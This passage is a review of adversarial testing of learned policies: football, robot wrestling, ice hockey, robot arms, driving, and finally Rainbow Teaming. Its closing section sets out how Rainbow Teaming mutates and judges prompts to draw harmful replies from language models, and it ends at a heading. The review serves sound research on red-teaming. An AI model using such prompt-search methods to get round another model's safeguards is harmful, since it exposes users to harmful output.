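Each position in the archive has been tested with TiZero and only one reference policy. The quickest further test would use the other 50 reference policies, which are already set up to play from the same positions. If many of them also did better than TiZero in fresh games, neither luck nor a peculiarity of one checkpoint would be a good explanation. If only the original reference policy did better, the position would be weaker evidence of a flaw in TiZero.

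Testing teams with a different training history would be more informative, because they are less likely to share TiZero's blind spots. jidiai's *GRF MARL*, a public code collection for the football game, includes suitable trained policies that a tester could put in TiZero's place. No one seems to have published a test of MADRID's positions on any of them.

Part of the reason may be practical. A January 2024 preprint by Samvelyan and colleagues pointed readers to a website for "visuals and code", but the version they published at a conference that May mentions only visuals. Without the stored coordinates, another group would have to repeat the search before testing the positions on a new team.

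## What do opponents trained to exploit a policy reveal?

MADRID looks for weaknesses by changing the starting position. A tester can also keep the usual starting position and train an adversarial policy, which only has to beat the target policy. The tester freezes the target policy so that it doesn't learn while the adversarial policy trains.

### Training against a frozen policy

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) sets out this method for games between simulated robots. Training is hard when both players are learning, because each player's best choice depends on what the other has learned so far. If one player never changes, the other can treat it as part of the environment, like the ground or the ball.

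In symbols, let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the opponent takes action a and the target takes action b. The target takes action b in state s with probability π(b | s). The opponent then faces an environment with

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

Training an opponent against a fixed policy is an ordinary single-player problem, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be used. The opponent doesn't need access to the target's network, but it must play many games against the target.

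Gleave and colleagues trained the opponent with PPO and gave it a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Bansal and colleagues had earlier trained the target policies by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. Training each adversarial policy took 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

For many products, it is realistic to assume that the target policy is frozen. Developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then stop training it, because further training could introduce new faults. An attacker who buys a copy of the product can practise against its policy for as long as they like.

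### Four games between robots

Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between two humanoid robots. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, as long as it stayed close to the goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids wrestle until one falls, and Sumo Ants is the same game with four-legged robots.

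Gleave and colleagues give these win rates for a normal opponent, trained by self-play, and for an adversarial one:

| Game | Normal opponent wins | Adversarial opponent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% |

Gleave and colleagues played 1,000 games for each pairing, enough that chance would typically move a rate of 86% by only about one percentage point. These figures are therefore much more precise than MADRID's scores, which come from four games a side.

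The adversarial goalkeeper and blocker never stand up. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes a penalty in which the goalkeeper drops to the ground and wiggles its legs, while the striker stamps about, waves an arm and falls over. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, says these opponents don't look challenging to a person, so testers would struggle to find them by hand.

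A sumo wrestler that lies down loses at once, so the adversarial wrestler learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The kneeling wrestler won 62% and 45% of games against the other two targets, fewer than the best normal opponents won. In Sumo Ants, the first version of *Adversarial Policies* (2019) reports that the adversary won at most 12% of games.

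Gleave and colleagues suggest that the ants are safer because each ant observes only 15 numbers about its opponent's position, compared with 24 for a humanoid, so an adversary has less to manipulate. That may be right, but the evidence is a single comparison between two kinds of body, and the difference could also arise because a four-legged robot is harder to knock over.

In the penalty shoot-out, Gleave and colleagues also tried goalkeepers that moved at random or lay limp. These won between 30% and 50% of the time, which makes the adversarial goalkeeper's result less impressive, since the kickers often fail even without a clever opponent. You Shall Not Pass is a clearer case because random and limp blockers won less than 1% of games, while the adversarial blocker, which also spends the game on the ground, won 86%.

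### Hiding the opponent from the target

To find out why the runner loses, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's movements from it by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with fixed numbers from a typical start. Nothing else about the runner changed. This "masked" runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, while the normal runner won 14%.

The same runner network won nearly all of its games once it could no longer observe the blocker. When it can see the blocker, then, it must lose because of what it observes, not because the blocker gets in its way. The blocker's strange positions lead the network to choose bad actions, and the runner falls over without being touched. The masked runner's wins also show that these games were winnable, serving the same purpose as a reference policy in MADRID.

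Unfamiliarity alone is not enough to beat the runner. Gleave and colleagues modelled the activity inside the runner's network during normal games, then measured how unusual the activity was against other opponents. The adversarial blocker caused the most unusual activity, but a random blocker came close, and random blockers almost never win. The adversarial blocker had to learn particular positions that make the runner fall.

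Masking makes the runner worse against normal opponents, because it needs to see them. The normal blocker won 78% of games against the masked runner, up from 47% against the unmasked one. Gleave compares the result to rock-paper-scissors, since the adversarial blocker beats the normal runner, the masked runner beats the adversarial blocker, and the normal blocker beats the masked runner. Self-play can go wrong in games with cycles like this.

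A student-style reproduction on an undated project page, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, got broadly similar results. Its adversarial opponents won 71% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 81% in Kick and Defend, but failed in Sumo Ants. Masking again worked in You Shall Not Pass, where the runner won 99.2% of games, but not in the other games. In those games, the target observes its opponent's position relative to its own, so when masking replaces that position with fixed numbers, the opponent seems to follow the target around. The project page suggests that Gleave and colleagues had adjusted the numbers as the target moved.

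The explanation for the wins is therefore well supported in You Shall Not Pass but less certain in the penalty shoot-out. Videos of the shoot-out do suggest the same explanation, since the kicker falls over or never kicks the ball.

Gleave and colleagues note as limits that they tested one family of games, that all the targets had learned by self-play, and that an opponent's movements fed almost directly into what the target observed. Football differs on the last point. A policy like TiZero observes where an opponent is but not how it holds its arms and legs, so an opponent has less scope to confuse it with odd poses. Opponents can still try to confuse it by moving to unusual places or making unusual choices.

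### Football and other team games

Kurach and colleagues used the same method in their football experiment when they trained one policy against a frozen one, though they weren't looking for faults. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, used it to look for faults in 20 football policies. They wanted to know whether an opponent learns faster if it has access to the internals of the target's network.

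Each target faced four kinds of opponent trained to exploit it. The first observed only the pitch. The second also received the target's probabilities for its next action and the target's estimate of how well it was doing. The third received the activity in the last layer of the target's network, and the fourth received all of this information. The third and fourth did as well after 5 million training steps as the first did after 50 million, and were stronger at the end of training.

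Developers can always inspect their own policy, while outsiders usually can't, which gives testers an advantage over attackers. However, each target had trained for only 50 million steps, half of them against the built-in bot. These teams were weak compared with TiZero, so beating them shows little about how easily an opponent could exploit a strong team.

Some developers already train such opponents while building a football team. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes a training scheme that uses an "exploiter" to uncover weaknesses in the main team's strategy. The exploiter starts afresh in every generation and plays only against the newest version of the main team.

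An exploiter can also be used to measure how exploitable a policy is. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on a two-player game in which a new PPO opponent trained against frozen policies from several standard methods until it stopped improving. Its final success rate against each policy was the estimate of exploitability. The opponent won more than half its games against the policies from every method.

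Such a figure is a lower bound, because a better opponent might win more often. If training fails to produce a winning opponent, the target may be sound, or training may have got stuck.

A further problem in real team games is that an attacking team may not be able to see the whole field. *SUB-PLAY*, by Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), splits the task by how many of the target's players are visible. Against ten players there would be eleven cases, from none visible to all ten. It trains a separate policy for each case and switches between them during play. Because some cases are rare, each policy also learns from experience gathered in neighbouring cases. In two small team games, this worked better than the method of Gleave and colleagues.

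A group at Penn State trained an adversarial bot to defeat a leading bot in the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) attacks StarCraft teams by adding neutral units, which take no part in the fight and are rewarded when the target team suffers damage or takes longer to finish its task.

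With these bystanders present, a team of eight marines won 8% of its battles, down from 95%. A larger mixed team fell from 96% to zero. The win rates don't show whether the bystanders confused the target team or just got in its way. A masking test like the one for the runner would help distinguish these explanations.

An adversary can also be a teammate, but then the team's failure may be only weak evidence of a flaw in the policy being tested. A football team will lose if one of its players keeps shooting at the wrong goal, however well the others play. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) deals with this by requiring the adversary's behaviour to be the best response to some possible partner. Pure sabotage doesn't normally meet this condition, so the remaining failures are more likely to reflect a weakness in the target.

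### Finding exploits in NHL 26

Game studios have reason to look for exploits, because players who find a sure way to score will use it repeatedly. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes earlier work at Electronic Arts in which agents tried to reach as much of a game as possible. This helps find broken scenery, but an agent that explores widely may never become good enough at scoring to expose a weak goalkeeper.

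In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tested the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Human playtesters normally search for ways to exploit this goalkeeper, and have to start again whenever developers change it. The researchers' program, RAID, trains one attacker after another against the goalkeeper, and each has to find a new way to score.

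The goalkeeper is part of the game's AI and doesn't learn during the test, so it serves as the frozen target. The attacker starts near the centre line with nobody else on the ice. It uses the same controller sticks and buttons as a human player, but it acts only once every five frames and its stick movements are smoothed, so that it can't succeed through superhuman reactions. It receives a reward for each goal and smaller rewards for moving the puck towards the net and taking shots that the game rates as good chances.

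Fuchs and colleagues first ran this training 20 times without encouraging variety. Each run took between 16 and 152 minutes and ended in one of two strategies. Nine attackers learned a snapshot from the left of the goal, and eleven learned a backhand shot from the right. More runs would probably have found the same two strategies until someone corrected the goalkeeper's weaknesses.

RAID avoids this by changing the reward. Each attacker trains until it scores on 90% of attempts or has not improved for 50,000 steps. It then plays until it has scored 100 goals, and RAID records its most common type of shot and the average position from which it shot. Later attackers get no reward for a strategy that uses the same type of shot from within two metres of that position.

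This list of past strategies resembles MADRID's archive, with the type and position of the shot as the descriptor. Unlike MADRID, RAID can't set its descriptor directly and has to train an attacker to find out where it will shoot from. The two-metre rule came from the game developers' feedback, and a playtester can change it without knowing reinforcement learning. Playtesters can also add strategies to the list at the start, such as goals that the designers want players to be able to score.

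Fuchs and colleagues ran RAID twice on a single PC, with different random seeds. Ten iterations took 14 hours, and 30 took 48 hours. In each run, the first ten attackers found both earlier strategies and eight others. After that, new strategies became rarer. RAID stores a strategy only if it scores on at least 10% of attempts, and 11 of the last 20 attackers in the longer run fell short.

When the researchers first showed RAID's results to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that playtesters had already found by hand. These exploits were still in the game because the experiment used an outdated version. Since the playtesters had found them independently, this is good evidence that RAID can find faults that matter to a studio. But Fuchs and colleagues don't say how many known exploits RAID missed, so its detection rate can't be calculated. They also don't report any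 exploit that was new to the developers.

Some attackers scored without shooting. The first version of the program recorded a strategy only when the attacker took a shot, so it missed these goals. The researchers then changed the rule to use the puck's last position before the goal. A rule for telling strategies apart has to cover the kinds of play a search might find.

The average position can also be a poor guide to where an attacker shoots from. One attacker shot from two places, depending on where it started, and took about a third of its shots from outside the two-metre circle around the average. Later attackers could still earn rewards for shooting from there. If an attacker divided its shots equally between two places more than four metres apart, the circle might contain none of them.

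RAID doesn't separate exploits from good hockey, because a high scoring rate may mean either that the goalkeeper reacts badly or that the attacker has created a chance no goalkeeper could save. MADRID uses reference policies to separate these cases, but Fuchs and colleagues had no second goalkeeper for comparison, so people have to watch the goals and decide. Even a goal that could have been saved isn't necessarily an exploit, because designers want some shots to go in.

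The two runs found many similar strategies, but the eighth strategy in each run did not appear in the other. So if a developer repairs the goalkeeper and a new run doesn't find the exploit, the repair may have worked or the search may have missed it. Replaying the old attacker is no more reliable, because it learned to beat the original goalkeeper, and a slight change in the goalkeeper's behaviour can make it fail even if the weakness remains. Playtesters therefore have to copy the strategy by hand and see whether it still works.

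### Starting positions and trained opponents compared

A chosen starting position can show that a policy makes a mistake in one situation, but a trained opponent has to reach that situation through legal moves from a normal start. MADRID found that an opponent can get past TiZero's defenders by dribbling slowly. To exploit this, a trained opponent would first have to win the ball and find room to dribble. If it could do so repeatedly and win matches that way, the weakness would clearly matter in full games.

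Normal opponents may not expose a weakness that a trained opponent finds. A blocker that lies on the ground follows the rules of its game, but no normal blocker would do this. How much this matters depends on who will face the policy. Someone trying to beat a video game's goalkeeper will copy any trick that works, but a warehouse robot may never meet anyone trying to confuse it.

Starting positions make it easier to see what went wrong, because the mistakes that Samvelyan and colleagues found happen within seconds of a known arrangement of players. A full match against an adversarial policy can show that the target loses without showing why, so Gleave and colleagues needed the masking test.

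The methods also differ in how much computation they need and how varied their results are. MADRID's football search took over eight days, while Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent in about eight hours, although the games are too different for a fair comparison. Samvelyan nevertheless describes MADRID as fast and free of training, in contrast to the computationally intensive training that others used to find opponents that beat top Go programs. MADRID fills an archive with thousands of positions, whereas ordinary adversarial training yields one opponent, which may rely on a single trick. RAID gets more variety than ordinary adversarial training but needs a new training run each time.

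A tester could combine the two methods by starting MADRID from positions that a trained opponent reaches. Each short replay would then help the tester identify which of the target's decisions lost the match.

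## Do these methods work on robots and driving systems?

Three years before MADRID, *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) used MAP-Elites to search for failures in a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The arm predicts which bottle on a table the person wants and helps by moving towards it. Each scenario sets the bottles' positions and how far the simulated person's steering strays from a straight line. The score is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of ten seconds.

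Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to know how much steering error the arm could handle when the bottles stood close together or far apart, so they used steering error and the distance between bottles as the descriptor. They didn't want the single worst scenario, in which a person always pushes the joystick the wrong way and never gets the bottle, because it is easy to guess and unlikely to happen. After 10,000 scenarios, MAP-Elites had filled 63% of the archive, compared with 48% for random sampling and 39% for CMA-ES, a standard optimizer that searched only for slow times.

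As expected, the arm often failed when the steering was erratic. It also failed with almost perfect steering if one bottle stood directly behind the other, because it stopped at the first bottle on its way to the second. The researchers traced this to a penalty that the arm's code tries to keep low. The penalty dropped near any bottle, so the arm overestimated the probability that the nearest bottle was the right one. When they removed the part of the formula that caused the drop, the arm reached the right bottle. They also reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm with a real joystick. A person could free the arm by pushing harder, so the fault would make the task harder but not impossible.

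Samvelyan and colleagues have no such evidence for TiZero's weaknesses. The arm followed formulas that a person could read and correct, whereas TiZero's behaviour comes from a neural network's learned weights.

### From game levels to robot scenes

Game research contributed to the robot work through level design rather than football. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) reviews the research, including searches for levels of the platform game Super Mario. A neural network trained on human-made levels generated the candidates, and each level's descriptor was its number of enemies and amount of open sky.

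Some of these levels had no route to the end, so for the cooking game Overcooked, the researchers added a repair step. A program changes each kitchen as little as possible to make it satisfy a list of rules. They later used the same step for robot scenes, where a random arrangement can put an object out of the arm's reach.

They also trained a neural network to predict how a scene would turn out, because simulating a robot is slow. The search uses these predictions to find scenes, and only a sample of those scenes is run in the simulator. The simulator's results are then used to improve the network. MADRID neither repairs its scenarios nor predicts their results.

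MADRID and the robot searches are still related, because Fontaine and Nikolaidis helped develop CMA-ME, the search algorithm MADRID uses. Samvelyan and colleagues combined CMA-ME with regret, which Fontaine and Nikolaidis had not used for the arm.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) continues the work on robots and comes largely from the same laboratory. It cites the arm experiments and a Samvelyan-led search for harmful prompts, but not MADRID, so its method, Q-DEG, is better described as related to MADRID than as derived from it.

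### How Q-DEG searches

Q-DEG tests vision-language-action models (VLAs), which control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate". VLAs learn mainly from recorded demonstrations, whereas TiZero learned by trial and error. Zhao and colleagues tested π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which all succeed in more than 96% of attempts at LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated pick-and-place tasks.

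The main loop is similar to the one used in football and runs the policy four times in each scene. The validity check, the score and the descriptor all had to change.

Q-DEG keeps the instruction the same and varies 25 numbers that describe the scene. Ten set the positions of the objects on the table, six set the position and angle of the camera, three set the position of the light, and six set the colours of the table and of reflections. Changing these numbers can leave the instruction no longer matching the scene. For example, the robot can't pick up "the bowl next to the plate" if the bowl has been placed far from the plate.

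In such cases, Q-DEG looks for the closest arrangement that fits the instruction, measured by the sum of the squared changes. It also subtracts this sum from the feedback that the search receives for the scene, which steers later proposals away from arrangements that need repair. The repair ensures only that the instruction still makes sense, so the scene may still have a camera angle or a colour of light on the table that a robot would never meet.

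The score is the share of the four runs that fail, except that a scene scores 0 if all four fail. This exception serves the same purpose as MADRID's reference policy. A single success shows that the task was possible, and because the target policy achieved it, the tester doesn't need a second policy. The researchers can also train on the successful run later.

However, Q-DEG gives no credit for the worst weaknesses. If a policy succeeds in a scene 5% of the time, there is about an 81% chance that all four runs will fail, and the scene will then score the same as one the policy always handles. Q-DEG also gives the same score to an impossible scene and to one where the policy always fails but another robot would easily succeed. A regret score with a good reference policy would rank the second scene near the top.

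The descriptor in football was the position of the ball, but a table-top scene has no single feature as important. Q-DEG instead sorts scenes by how the policy's network responds to them. At the start of each run, it records the activity in the last hidden layer before the network produces an action, which is 1,024 to 4,096 numbers depending on the model. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, reduces these to the two combinations that vary most across a sample of scenes. These two values place the scene in a 100 by 100 grid. Two scenes that look different to a person can fall in the same cell if the network responds to them in nearly the same way.

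This saves the tester from guessing which features matter, but the archive is harder to read. Anybody can look up what TiZero does when the ball is by the left corner flag, but somebody has to look at the scenes in a cell of Q-DEG's archive to work out what the cell represents. The two values also keep only about half of the variation in the original numbers.

Having so few possible scores also causes a problem for CMA-ME, which ranks scenarios by how much they improve their cells. With Q-DEG's scores, many of these improvements would be exactly 0, which gives the search no guidance on where to go next. Q-DEG uses a later version, CMA-MAE, which measures improvement against a threshold in each cell that rises slowly. If a scene with a score of 0.75 lands in a new cell, it counts as an improvement of 0.75, and the threshold moves a tenth of the way to that score, from 0 to 0.075. A second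 scene with the same score in the same cell still counts as an improvement of 0.675, where CMA-ME would count it as 0. The search can therefore stay in a productive area for a while before the shrinking improvements push it elsewhere.

### What Q-DEG found

Zhao and colleagues gave each search method 3,200 runs, enough for 800 scenes. They counted the scenes in which the policy both failed and succeeded at least once. One comparison method drew scenes at random from a narrow range around the default. The other used CMA-ES to look for failures, without rewarding variety.

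All three methods found hundreds of such scenes. CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG for two of the models, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. Q-DEG found the most for π0.5, the most robust model. Zhao and colleagues also sampled scenes at random from the whole permitted range. This found 179 such scenes for π0.5, but an average of only 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST, because those two policies failed every run in most of the sampled scenes.

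These counts include some scenes where the policy failed by chance. π0.5 succeeds in 98.4% of runs on the default tasks, so it would fail at least one of four runs about 6% of the time, and some ordinary scenes would be counted too. Fresh runs on the same scenes are a better test. Zhao and colleagues set aside a fifth of each method's scenes and ran the original policies four more times on each. Samvelyan and colleagues don't report fresh runs.

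In these new runs, π0.5 succeeded 77.4% of the time in the random scenes, 55.0% in the CMA-ES scenes and 38.0% in Q-DEG's scenes. No random scene can have had a success rate above 75% in the runs that selected it, so the higher average in the new runs shows that luck affected the selection. Q-DEG's scenes stayed hard, so they do expose real weaknesses in π0.5. For π0-FAST, however, Q-DEG's scenes were the easiest of the three sets, despite their greater variety. The policy succeeded in 54.8% of runs there, compared with 29.2% in the random scenes and 27.9% in the CMA-ES scenes.

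### Training on the policy's own successes

Zhao and colleagues then trained each policy on the shortest successful run from each scene they had not set aside. They mixed in a tenth of the original training data so that the policy would not forget the default tasks. The table gives success rates before and after training on Q-DEG's scenes.

| Model | Default tasks | Random scenes | CMA-ES scenes | Q-DEG scenes |
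|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% → 89.6% | 29.2% → 48.7% | 27.9% → 29.8% | 54.8% → 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% → 93.8% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 47.2% → 69.1% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% → 95.6% | 77.4% → 88.1% | 55.0% → 58.0% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

π0.5 made the largest gain, from 38.0% to 81.8%, in scenes from the same search that supplied the training data. This kind of search draws many similar scenes from one area, so the scenes set aside for testing may closely resemble some that π0.5 trained on. The CMA-ES scenes are a stricter test, and π0.5 gained only three points on them. OpenVLA-OFT improved by 22 to 30 points on every adversarial set, while π0-FAST improved clearly only in the random scenes.

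All three models got worse at the default tasks. Each made 500 attempts, so the drop in π0.5's success rate from 98.4% to 95.6% means it failed 22 times instead of 8. A robot would fail more often after this training than before it if fewer than about 6% of the scenes it encountered were like Q-DEG's and the rest were like the default tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement depends on the search. π0.5 averaged 67.2% over the four test sets before the extra training. It averaged 80.9% after training on Q-DEG's scenes, 79.1% after training on CMA-ES's scenes, and 75.7% after training on scenes chosen at random from the whole permitted range. The choice of search method mattered more for OpenVLA-OFT, which averaged 79.2% with Q-DEG's scenes and 64.8% with CMA-ES's.

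### Trials on a real arm

To test whether the training helps outside the simulator, Zhao and colleagues set up two tasks for a real Kinova arm: reaching a bowl in the middle of a table and reaching a bowl next to a plate. They built simulated copies of both tasks and trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each. They ran each search in simulation for 832 runs and trained the policy on its successes. For a fair comparison, they gave the original policy the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations.

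The policy trained on Q-DEG's scenes did better on the real table than the original policy or the policies trained on scenes from the simpler searches. The other policies often moved the gripper to the same wrong place, such as an empty area to one side of the bowl. This suggests they had learned where a bowl usually stood in training instead of how to locate it.

The trials were small, with 20 attempts per policy at each task, so two equally good policies could easily differ by three successes. An attempt counted as a success if the gripper got around the rim of the right bowl within three minutes, even if the arm didn't lift the bowl. The trials tested only the training, not whether Q-DEG's scenes cause failures in reality. To show that, somebody would have to rebuild the scenes on a real table, as Fontaine and Nikolaidis did with their bottles.

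### Changing another driver's path

A car that swerves across three lanes to hit the target policy's car will cause a crash, but testers learn little from the crash about how well the target drives. They therefore need scenarios that are both difficult and believable. Two recent methods start from a few seconds of recorded traffic and change the path of one other road user.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents one of them, ADV-0. In a simulator, ADV-0 replays nine-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of city traffic. A neural network trained on recorded traffic proposes 32 paths for the other vehicle. For each path, ADV-0 estimates J, the total reward that the target policy would earn. The policy gains reward for progress along the route and loses it for crashing or leaving the road.

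In the ideal version of the method, the probability of choosing a path Y is

p(Y) ∝ p_traffic(Y) · exp(−J(Y) / τ)

where p_traffic(Y) is the probability of the path in normal traffic, and τ controls how much difficulty counts. In an invented example with τ = 10, an ordinary path has a traffic probability of 10% and leaves the target with a reward of 40, while a sudden cut-in has a probability of 1% and leaves it with 10. ADV-0 would choose the cut-in about twice as often as the ordinary path. If the cut-in had a traffic probability of only 0.01%, ADV-0 would choose it about a fiftieth as often. The formula thus favours difficult paths but still holds back those that hardly ever occur.

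Rare paths seldom appear among only 32 proposals, so ADV-0 also trains the network that proposes them. It compares pairs of paths and makes the one that is worse for the target more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original traffic model. Developers use nearly the same procedure to train language models on people's preferences between two answers. ADV-0 alternates between training the network and training the target policy, so the network has to keep finding new weaknesses.

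Simulating every proposed path would take too long, so ADV-0 compares each one with the last few paths the target drove in the same scene and works out where they would collide. This estimate ignores the target's reaction to the new path, but the researchers checked it against 12,800 full simulations. When two paths led to clearly different rewards, the estimate put them in the right order 80% of the time.

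Unlike MADRID and Q-DEG, ADV-0 has no archive and does not use regret. The researchers took the idea of training a policy and its adversary in turn from a 2017 method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, and they describe the link to regret-based environment design as "conceptual". Among the game methods, ADV-0 most resembles the one Gleave and colleagues used to train opponents against frozen policies. Its traffic model has no counterpart in the game methods, because the rules of a game already limit what an opponent can do.

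### Difficult or merely unfair?

In tests with fixed target policies, ADV-0 raised the crash rate of a driver trained by reinforcement learning from 16.8% in recorded traffic to 40.7%. For a hand-written driver that adjusts its speed to the car in front, the rate rose from 19.0% to 45.8%. A crude rule that steers the other vehicle into the target's path produced even higher rates, 69.6% and 74.7% respectively. Since such a simple rule can cause so many crashes, a crash rate means little unless the tester also knows how realistic the scenarios are.

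ADV-0 selects paths to lower the target's whole reward, which turns up failures that a search for crashes would miss. In the full simulations, these paths led to crashes in 51% of cases and to other failures, such as stalling at a junction, in 21%. Paths selected only for their chance of a collision led to crashes in 57% of cases and to other failures in 8%. The average penalty for unnatural driving was 11.4 for ADV-0's paths, 12.0 for the collision-only paths, and 9.8 for paths chosen at random from the traffic model.

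Another car's path can be realistic and still make a crash unavoidable. For example, no driver can stop in time if a car pulls out two metres ahead. ADV-0 has no reference policy to filter out such cases.

The training results are indirect evidence that at least some of the crashes in ADV-0's scenarios were avoidable. Drivers trained only on recorded traffic crashed 37.4% of the time in those scenarios, and drivers trained with ADV-0 crashed 28.9% of the time. Training with ADV-0 also lowered the crash rate in ordinary recorded traffic, from 20.9% to 15.9%, whereas Q-DEG's training made its policies worse at ordinary tasks. But a driver that crashes in a fifth of ordinary scenes has a lot of room for improvement, so a better driver might gain less.

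### An adjustable balance

The other method, SAGE, lets the tester choose the balance between difficulty and realism. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) train it by ranking any path that follows the road map's rules above any path that breaks them, however difficult the second path is for the target. SAGE weighs difficulty against realism only among paths that follow the rules. When the researchers removed the map rule, the network learned to take shortcuts off the road.

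SAGE trains two versions of its traffic network, one that mostly favours difficulty and one that mostly favours realism. It then mixes their weights:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ_realistic + λ · θ_difficult

Here θ stands for all of a network's parameters, and λ ranges from 0 to 1. A tester can make the other driver more or less aggressive by changing λ, without retraining. This works because both versions started from the same network and remain similar enough that a mixture of the two still drives sensibly.

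The table compares SAGE at three settings with the crude hand-written attack and with CAT, an earlier method that picks the path most likely to cause a collision. The "recorded driver" repeats its original path whatever happens, while the "trained driver" can react. The two penalties come from the tests with the recorded driver, and lower penalties are better.

| Method | Recorded driver crashes | Trained driver crashes | Unnatural behaviour | Crossing lines |
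|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, most realistic | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, balanced | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, most difficult | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.43 | 1.08 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 8.94 | 9.08 |
| Hand-written attack | 100% | 65.6% | 2.80 | 7.72 |

The trained driver's column matters more, because the recorded driver does not try to avoid anything. At its most difficult setting, SAGE causes nearly as many crashes as CAT, with much lower penalties. Against a driver that can react, the balanced setting's crash rate is only 2.5 percentage points higher than that of the most realistic setting.

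SAGE's low penalties are partly to be expected, because its training rewards realism and following the map. But when Nie and colleagues compared the speeds and accelerations in each method's paths with those in recorded traffic, SAGE at its most difficult setting was further from real traffic than CAT on both measures. They suggest that SAGE finds rare but sensible manoeuvres. That may be true, but statistics alone can't distinguish a rare manoeuvre from an unrealistic one.

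### Evidence from real traffic

Both methods start from real recordings, but once they change a path, the scenario is no longer real. ADV-0 therefore also tested its drivers on dangerous moments from real traffic. It searched 500 further recordings for events such as a time to collision under 0.4 seconds, a very hard stop or an unusual pattern of movement. It then replayed these events in the simulator without an adversary, and in one version the other vehicles could react to the driver being tested.

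In that version, drivers trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63.5% of episodes, compared with 89.5% for drivers trained only on recorded traffic. The average shortest time to a collision also rose, from 0.59 to 0.99 seconds, so it is unlikely that near misses fell only because more of them became crashes, which are counted separately. These results are the best evidence that ADV-0's training helps with events its adversary did not generate, although all the driving was simulated and near misses remained common.

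The ADV-0 paper also offers a theorem about performance on real roads. It states that a driver's expected reward in real traffic is lower than its reward against the adversary by at most

(γ · V · √2 / (1 − γ)) · √D

where V is the largest total reward possible, γ is the discount factor and D measures how far the adversary's network has moved from the original traffic model. The proof assumes that the original model matches real traffic. Even if it does, the numbers make the result useless in practice. With the researchers' own γ of 0.99 and the value of 0.27 that they report for the network's drift, the limit comes to about 73 times V. Two total rewards between −V and V can never differ by more than 2V, so the theorem rules nothing out.

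## Do these methods work on language models?

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) is MADRID's closest descendant. It appeared a month after the MADRID preprint, shares its first author and three others, and cites the football work as its direct inspiration. The method searches for prompts that make a language model give harmful replies, which is known as red teaming. A language model is also a policy, because it chooses each next word based on the text so far, and most parts of the football search have a counterpart in Rainbow Teaming.

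| Part of the search | MADRID | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Starting positions of 20 players and the ball | A prompt |
| Descriptor | Where the ball starts | Risk category and attack style |
| How scenarios change | Random noise | A language model rewrites the prompt |
| What decides which one stays | Estimated regret | A judge model compares two replies |
| Size of the archive | 160 cells for each of 51 reference policies | 100 cells |

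### How the search rewrites prompts

The archive is a ten-by-ten grid. One side lists risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and the other lists attack styles, such as role play or misspellings.

Random noise would turn a sentence into gibberish, so a language model called the mutator makes the changes. In each iteration, the program picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a different cell to fill. The mutator rewrites the prompt first to fit the new risk category, then to fit the new attack style. The target model replies, and the judge model compares this reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful reply.

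MADRID moves the players, then looks up which cell the ball is in. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before it writes a prompt, which lets it make more attempts at cells where it has found only weak prompts. However, it doesn't check that the mutator followed its instructions, so a prompt in the role-play column may contain no role play.

The program also discards the rewrites that share too much wording with the original, about 24% of them. Without this filter, the success rate against Meta's Llama 2 rose from 92% to 99%, but only because the search reused a few effective prompts in many cells.

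Samvelyan and colleagues compared the full program with two simpler versions. One wrote every prompt from scratch, much like the version of MADRID that drew every football position afresh. The other rewrote stored prompts but never moved them to a different cell. The full program did better than both, so prompts that work for one kind of harm seem to be useful starting points for others.

### What happened to regret

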